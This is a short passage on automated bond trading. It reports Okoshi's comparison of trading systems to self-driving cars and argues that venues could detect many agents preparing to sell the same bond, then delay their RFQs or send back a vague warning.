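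At the Boston summit, Okoshi compared automated trading to a self-driving car. He worried less about his own car than about the other drivers, and expected the system to become safer as more people used it. More users help if they want to make different trades, because each is a possible counterparty for the others, but not if the same news leads them all to sell.

A venue is better placed than any approver to notice when many agents are preparing to sell the same bond, because it sees requests from many clients. It could count these agents and delay some of their RFQs, or return the RFQs to the traders with a warning that demand is one-sided. The warning would have to be vague enough not to reveal other clients' orders, and the venue would have to accept less trading on the days when it could earn the most.
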